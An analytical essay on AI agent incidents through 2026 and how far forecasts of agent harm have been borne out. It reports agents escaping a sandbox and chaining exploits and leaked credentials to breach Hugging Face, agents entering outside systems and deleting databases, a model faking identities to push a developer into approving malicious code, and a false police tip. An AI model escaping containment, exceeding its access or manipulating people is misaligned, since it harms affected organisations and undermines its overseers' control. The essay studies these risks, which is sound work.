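This is the strongest support for the second explanation, since it comes from outsiders who considered the alternatives. However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. Their verdict also covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned models. It helps explain why no agent has taken over a company's systems for its own purposes, but not why a deleted database led to a weekend of work rather than a huge financial loss.

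Safety that depends on limited ability also weakens as agents become more capable. If the trend continued, time horizons grew by another factor of about 2.5 between mid-July and early December. In November, METR reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, AI speeding up AI research, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. SiliconANGLE describes that threshold as progress at twice the pace it had before AI contributed.

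Agents' judgement seems to have improved less than their technical skill. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test is different from judging whether to run a dangerous command, but if the gap extends to such decisions, an agent could become able to get past a barrier well before it reliably recognises that it shouldn't.

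### When an agent can enlarge its own reach

Permissions and ability aren't separate protections, because one can undo the other. A weak agent can damage only what people have let it touch. For an agent that can find passwords and break into systems, the value within reach is closer to this:

*V* = *G* + *t* × *s* × *W*

*G* is the value that people gave the agent access to, *W* is the value behind the barrier, *t* is the chance that the agent tries to get through, and *s* is the chance that it succeeds if it tries. *V* is an average over many agents, since any one agent either gets through or doesn't.

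Suppose a bank gives an agent a test system worth $1 million on a network that holds $10 billion. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of both trying to break out into the network and succeeding, the network adds an average of $10,000 to the value within its reach, which the bank can almost ignore. If the chance is one in a thousand, the network adds $10 million, ten times what the bank granted. Halving the agent's permissions would then reduce the total only from $11 million to $10.5 million. The bank would gain far more by strengthening the barrier around the test system or by making the agent less inclined to try to cross it.

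The attack on Hugging Face fits the second situation. The agents' sandboxes let them use an internal service for downloading software packages, which had its own internet connection. They exploited flaws in the service to make it send requests for them. They then found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, which helped them exploit two previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. A list of the agents' original permissions would have included little more than a sandbox and the package service, because each gain in access made the next one possible.

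The agents also shared what they found, and OpenAI thinks this gave them abilities well beyond those of any one agent. A time horizon describes one agent working on one task, so a company that knows its model has a horizon of 20 hours still doesn't know what a thousand copies could do with a shared message board.

One could reply that the attack shows what happens when permissions are set but not enforced, because OpenAI's sandboxes had holes and the company had removed several of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. OpenAI's own tests provide good evidence for this. Attacks fell a hundredfold when models had ChatGPT's instructions and harness, and the company found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in a set of the agents' sessions.

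But the hundredfold reduction is in *t*, the chance that an agent tries, and an agent that does try is just as able to break in. A large relative reduction can also leave many attempts. If an unprotected agent attacked infrastructure in one session out of ten, a protected one would do so in one out of a thousand, and a company that ran a million protected sessions would see a thousand attempts. These rates are invented for illustration, and few sessions are as likely to lead to an attack as an impossible hacking test.

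OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. Most complex software contains such flaws, so it also isn't quite fair to call the sandbox faulty. A sandbox with undiscovered flaws protects well against an agent that mixes up two folders, but much less well against a capable one that spends days looking for a way out.

The reply fits the other companies' incidents better. In the four cases covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's setup had mistakenly connected it to the real internet, so Claude didn't need to escape from anything. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also used an internet connection that its testers hadn't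 intended, to look up answers on GitHub, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

People disagree about how much blame such a setup mistake deserves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the misconfiguration explained its incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from that claim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. By the test of cause used for outages, both the misconfiguration and Claude's behaviour mattered, because the break-in would not have happened without the connection, or if Claude had recognised that the systems were real and stopped.

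Narrow permissions can also fail without any technical flaw, because an agent may persuade someone with broader permissions to act for it. According to TechTarget, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that an Anthropic model had created fake online identities during a test and used them to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. The developer could have approved the code, which the agent did not have permission to do.

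Neither limited permissions nor limited ability explains why the harm at Hugging Face on 12 July wasn't worse. With the access they had, wiping servers would have been much easier than getting into them. But the agents' goal was to pass a test, and destroying other people's work wouldn't have helped. This is the clearest evidence for the fifth explanation. That goal is unreliable protection, though, because it came from the agents' training and task. A different task might have given them a reason to delete things, and even in this attack a few of them destroyed some data.

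### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would be to give the same model different levels of access. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's independence separately from its capability, so the comparison is feasible. A company with thousands of coding agents could give a random half of them credentials that work only on test systems. If accidents in that half do much less harm, limited permissions are preventing much of the harm. If the agents in that half keep finding other credentials, the limits are weaker than they look.

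A new model release allows the opposite comparison, because ability often jumps while access stays the same. Fewer accidents after the release would suggest that agents' mistakes were the main problem. If agents entered systems without permission more often, that would suggest a lack of skill had been holding them back. Both changes could happen in the same month, so the company would have to count accidents and unauthorized entries separately.

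Logs of failed attempts would provide evidence sooner than accidents do. Each entry could record what the agent tried to reach and what stopped it, such as a missing password, a failed attack, a block by a second model or the agent's own decision to stop. That decision is the best available evidence about the agent's aims. Anthropic has shown that very large sets of transcripts can be searched for incidents. It scanned about 481 million for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no others as serious as the four it already knew about. But an earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed one of those four, so a clean result is only as reliable as the search.

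Recoverability and stakes are easier to measure. Incident reports could show how much was recovered by giving the loss on the first day and again a month later. Researchers could test whether low stakes kept the harm small by comparing losses from similar mistakes at organisations of different sizes. If losses grow in proportion to the size of the organisation, then much of the good record so far is due to the victims being small, and losses should increase as larger organisations give agents the same access.

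Outsiders can't do most of this without the companies' help. METR received some help from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the study.

Until somebody collects such data, luck remains a plausible alternative to all five explanations. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, wrote that it was "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). If the chance of a billion-dollar accident were 20% a year, two years would still pass without one 64% of the time.

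## Which forecasts has the record borne out so far?

Forecasts of clumsy, mostly harmless agents have been the most accurate so far. No agent mishap has caused losses close to those in the disaster forecasts, though most of those forecasts have not yet reached their deadlines, and some will do so at the end of December 2026. The clearest error was in timing, as agents broke into other organisations' systems about two years before the date Metaculus members had expected.

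### The written forecasts

| Forecast | Kind of event | Mechanism | Timing | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz, 2023: feeble agents, then costly incidents | right | right | close for the model, a year early on the calendar | losses rose, then levelled off | mostly undated |
| Constantin, 2023: harmless through the 2020s | right until 2026 | in doubt | in doubt | small so far | open until 2030 |
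| *AI 2027*: stumbling agents | right | right | right for 2025 | no figure given | closed |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: manageable accidents | right so far | mixed | no date given | small so far | open, no deadline |
| Forrester, 2025: a public breach, then dismissals | breaches, but no known dismissals | plausible | within 2026 | no minimum given | open until 31 December 2026 |
| Willison, 2026: a "Challenger disaster" | not yet | the habit yes, the attack no | within a year | no minimum given | open until early January 2027 |
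| Gartner, 2026: AI shuts down national infrastructure | not yet | not yet | by 2028 | no minimum given | open |

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo's team calls its own passage on unreliable agents "broadly accurate" and thinks coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than it expected. The team was also right that computer-use agents would struggle to find regular users. For numerical predictions such as benchmark scores and company valuations, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

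They were less sure about their prediction that deployed models would stop producing incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which they consider just as extreme. But their prediction excluded behaviour that users provoke, and users had provoked some of Grok's behaviour.

The accidents of 2025 support the scenario's passage, though a
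forecast without a number is easy to grade well. The clumsy period also seems to have ended roughly when the scenario said it would. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) writes that two models released in November 2025 turned coding agents from tools that often made mistakes into ones "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis". The worst deletions came after that, probably because people trust a reliable agent with more. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both lost their databases in 2026.

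The scenario predicted hacking by AIs too late. The review says it was unclear how well AIs could hack on their own, and the scenario's first model that might break into servers and copy itself appears in January 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into servers, and OpenAI didn't notice for days. There is no sign that the agents copied themselves. In September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7% chance that anyone would confirm by the end of 2026 that the agents had taken OpenAI's model weights.

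Mowshowitz's forecasts were good for 2023. He expected agents to become economically important with a model like GPT-4.5. That model came out in February 2025, the same month as Claude Code, which had annualized revenue of over $500 million by September. His fallback date, about a year after he wrote, was too early. He also expected incidents to cost ever larger sums. The largest known loss rose about a thousandfold in the year between Fowler's eggs and Lobstar Wilde's tokens, but has hardly risen since.

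Constantin's forecast now looks doubtful. Either the agents in the July attack had more of the causal understanding and stable goals that she thought a dangerous agent would need, or a serious break-in doesn't require them.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that accidents would stay manageable, but only partly for the reason they gave. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club gave agents full access without a long trial, and recovered their data from copies they didn't know existed. Narayanan and Kapoor also treated an agent's escape as speculative, but an agent has since escaped.

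Forrester's forecast is nearly fulfilled. Agents caused public breaches in 2026, but nobody is known to have lost a job over one, and it isn't clear that a test inside OpenAI counts as the kind of business deployment Forrester meant. Willison's forecast runs until early January 2027. He and the hosts of the podcast where he made it revisited some of their January predictions in late July, but he gave no verdict in his written note about the episode. His prediction that the industry would solve sandboxing in 2026 looks likely to fail, since an OpenAI model got unauthorised internet access again in September.

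### The odds on forecasting platforms

Forecasters were right about the trend in unauthorised access by AI systems but wrong about its speed. On Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), they gave a 5% chance that such a report would appear before 2025, and none did. In October 2024 Metaculus members put 95% on the same event before 2033, and traders on Manifold's question of the same name put 88% on it in April 2025.

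The forecast dates were much too late. In July 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated environment?* (2025) was July 2028, and the middle half of the estimates ran from January 2027 to May 2030. The Hugging Face attack came before that range began, though the forecast came from only 14 people.

Forecasts of the odds of a disaster are harder to score because few of their deadlines have passed. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely blame AI hacking for such a disaster by the end of 2024. Metaculus members gave this a 1% chance, and the question resolved No. In mid-2025, Manifold traders gave a 15% chance to a $1 billion AI incident by the end of that year, and no agent mishap came close to that amount.

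| Event | Last known odds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident worth $1 billion, by the end of 2026 | 25% (late 2025) | open for a few more weeks |
| Loss of control with over $100 million in damage, during 2026 | 22% (spring 2026) | behaviour seen, damage not known to be near |
| AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, before 2032 | 80% (about November 2025) | open |
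| AI malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, before 2032 | 40% (about November 2025) | open |
| AI incident worth $1 billion, by the end of 2030 | 71% (2025) | open |
| An AI cheats someone of at least $500 without instructions, before 2030 | 60% (July 2025) | open |

The last row, from Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, sets a far lower bar than the others, but it requires the agent to deceive its victim on purpose, so an expensive cloud bill or a mistaken transfer doesn't qualify.

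A newer survey gives lower estimates than the 80% on Metaculus. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% for the general public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, though this is only approximate because the figures are medians.

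An accident that kills 100 people would count in both this survey and the Metaculus question, so the death criterion can't explain why the survey's figure is 16% and Metaculus's is 80%. Metaculus members may mostly expect accidents that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and kill few people, or they may be more worried than the survey's respondents. The survey closed on 10 June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the break-ins. Its respondents most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks.

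The forecasts in the survey of 24 AI risks mentioned earlier also remain unresolved. Axios reports that the survey's 272 experts were judging the period from 2025 to 2030. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that a catastrophe could also be intangible, such as a collapse of democratic norms, and counting deaths or dollars would not settle a forecast of that kind.

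### Was the Hugging Face attack an early disaster?

The best case for calling the Hugging Face breach a disaster is based on what went wrong rather than how much damage it did. OpenAI had warnings and carried on, as NASA did before the Challenger accident. Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, calls the days without human monitoring "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure", in addition to misaligned models and weak infrastructure. Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the breach as the first truly concerning one by an AI.

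The attack therefore closely matches the mechanism Willison and Rehberger described, but it is a poor match for the event, because Willison's worst case was a worm that an attacker started. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Willison (2026) told readers in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* not to dismiss the attack as a marketing stunt, but he didn't say that it fulfilled his forecast. The attack also doesn't meet the threshold in any forecast that set one, since nobody died and no published loss is close to $100 million.

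One could instead call it a near miss. Hugging Face hosts more than a million models and datasets that other people download and run. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the agents had enough control to change the company's private source code. If they had added something harmful to it, or to a popular model, the damage could have spread to thousands of organisations. No known barrier stopped them from trying, but sabotage wouldn't have helped them pass their test.

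A sceptic can object, with some justification, that almost any break-in looks like a near miss if we imagine a different intruder. The objection is weaker here because agents on similar models could have been given a different task the following week. Scott Alexander makes a related point in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He dislikes the word "magic" in these arguments because sceptics once said that AI would need magic to get billions of dollars of computing power, and companies then got it by ordinary means.

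The case for "neither" is that OpenAI had removed safeguards its customers' agents have, and that Hugging Face found the intruder within days and recovered. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July OpenAI had found no other activity of similar severity or scale, although OpenAI later disclosed more cases and rated two of them critical. Some forecasting questions would exclude the attack. For example, Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems*, which runs until 2045, concerns a *deployed* system, and OpenAI was only testing these agents. State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* predicted that an AI attack would lead to an emergency debate at NATO or the United Nations, but none had as of July 2026.

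The attack seems best described as a near miss, because the agents already had the access that a much larger harm would have required. That doesn't fulfil a forecast of a disaster, but it does fulfil the forecasts of unauthorised access, and early. The attack also fits badly with the idea of a stumbling agent, since the agents did something very difficult quite well.

### What 72 incidents without a disaster show

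The ROGUE-AI catalogue has 72 publicly reported cases of harm in the wild, and none was a disaster. Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation called the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 72 incidents:

3 / 72 ≈ 4.2%

The rule estimates how high the chance *p* of an incident ending in disaster could be before a record with no disasters became surprising. The chance of no disaster in 72 incidents is (1 − *p*)⁷², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.1%. Counting only the 62 incidents without an attacker raises the limit to 4.8%.

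This limit is weak, because at 4% per incident we would expect about three disasters in the next 72 incidents, and the last 72 entered the catalogue in less than two years. The lack of disasters so far is also only weak evidence against someone who had been quite worried. If a forecaster had expected a 34% chance of at least one disaster among these incidents, or about 0.6% per incident, the chance of seeing none would still have been 66%. The record is therefore only one and a half times as likely if disasters are impossible as it is if this forecaster was right.

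Even the 4% limit assumes that the incidents are independent and alike, and they are neither. An agent buying eggs with one person's card can't cause a billion-dollar loss, so its record tells us nothing about whether an agent at a bank could. Nobody has sorted the 72 cases by whether a loss of that size was possible, but if it was possible in only 5, for example, the limit for such settings would be about 45%. (The shortcut would give 60%, but it is too crude for so few cases.)

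Many incidents also share a cause, and ten reports of the same fault are closer to one independent trial than to ten. OpenAI, for example, traced a handful of reports of deleted home folders to the same mistake by GPT-5.6. Agents keep changing too, so a clean record with the agents of 2025 is weaker evidence about the agents of 2027, which will probably be more capable and have more access.

A billion-dollar accident would almost certainly become public, but many small ones don't, so the 72 incidents are probably only part of the total. If they were a tenth of all harmful incidents, the limit would fall to about 0.4% per incident. But it would apply to ten times as many incidents, so the total number of disasters it allows would stay the same.

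### How the answer depends on the spread of losses

Another approach is to ask how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. In many areas, such as insurance claims and city sizes, a *Pareto distribution* describes the largest values fairly well. Under it, the chance that a loss of at least *m* also exceeds a larger amount *x* is:

P(loss > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)^α

The exponent α measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A loss ten times as large is ten times as rare if α = 1, but only about three times as rare if α = 0.5. The $441,000 market value of Lobstar Wilde's tokens is a convenient starting point, and $1 billion is about 2,270 times that.

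| Exponent | Chance that an incident of at least $441,000 exceeds $1 billion | Chance of at least one such disaster in ten incidents of that size |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 1 in 2,270 | 0.4% |
| α = 0.5 | 1 in 48 | 19% |

Nobody knows the exponent for agent mishaps. Only four of the main cases have a known dollar loss, and all four losses are below $441,000 if tokens are valued at what they actually sold for. These cases also became known partly because they made good stories. A larger sample could still mislead, because small losses are little evidence of how the largest ones are distributed.

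The brackets in Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused* imply that a few traders put about 15% on a three-day loss above $1 billion (or 1,000 deaths) and 5% on one above $100 billion (or 100,000 deaths). That threefold drop over a hundredfold increase in losses corresponds to an exponent of about 0.24, an even slower decline than in the second row. These odds show how pessimistic a forecast can be, but they don't establish the actual exponent.

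The Pareto formula also sets no upper limit on losses, while a small firm can lose no more than its own value and whatever it holds for others. The calculation therefore makes most sense for organisations large enough to lose a billion dollars, but the public record covers those organisations worst.

### Did the mishaps lead to fixes or complacency?

In December 2025 Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused real economic harm in a headline case. Accidents have since made headlines without causing large financial losses, and the organisations closest to them responded. Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, and Replit separates development databases from live ones. Hugging Face closed both routes the agents had used to run code on its systems. OpenAI paused some of its training twice. These changes limit what an agent can do or make the damage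 easier to undo, so they should last longer than a new instruction in a prompt.

Other companies acted only after an accident of their own. By early August OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that a model had broken into another organisation's systems during testing. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, according to a CNN report that Willison quotes. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that Anthropic did not say it was cutting its internal tests off from the live internet until October. It had just reported that Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website.

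There is less evidence that other people's accidents made ordinary users careful. In May 2026, after the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, Willison wrote in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* of his "disturbing realization" that casual and professional ways of using coding agents were converging. The standing approval rules that many Claude Code users had written by June also suggest little added caution, as does IBM's finding that most organisations left their AI policy unchanged after an incident. People can also dismiss a warning as marketing, a word Willison counted 81 times in one online discussion of the Hugging Face attack.

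Companies bought and sold more protection without slowing the release of new models. *More agents go rogue* (Hof, 2026) lists a rush of new security products in September, including a kill switch for agents and a way to reverse their actions. In the same week, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Xiaomi all released new models. The two are compatible because a company that buys better controls may then feel safe giving its agents more access. Nobody has measured whether controls are improving faster than access is growing, which determines whether the risk falls.

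Governments mostly produced proposals. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". Six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models. Senator Mark Warner, who had called for testing by the National Security Agency before the disclosure, said the attack showed why it was needed.

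The US government had already taken a stronger step on 12 June, when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Hugging Face attack can't have prompted the suspension, because the public didn't learn of it until more than a month later. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected smaller accidents to lead to protective laws before a global catastrophe could happen. The closest developments so far are the July bills and California's November recommendations for wider incident reporting and emergency shutdowns.
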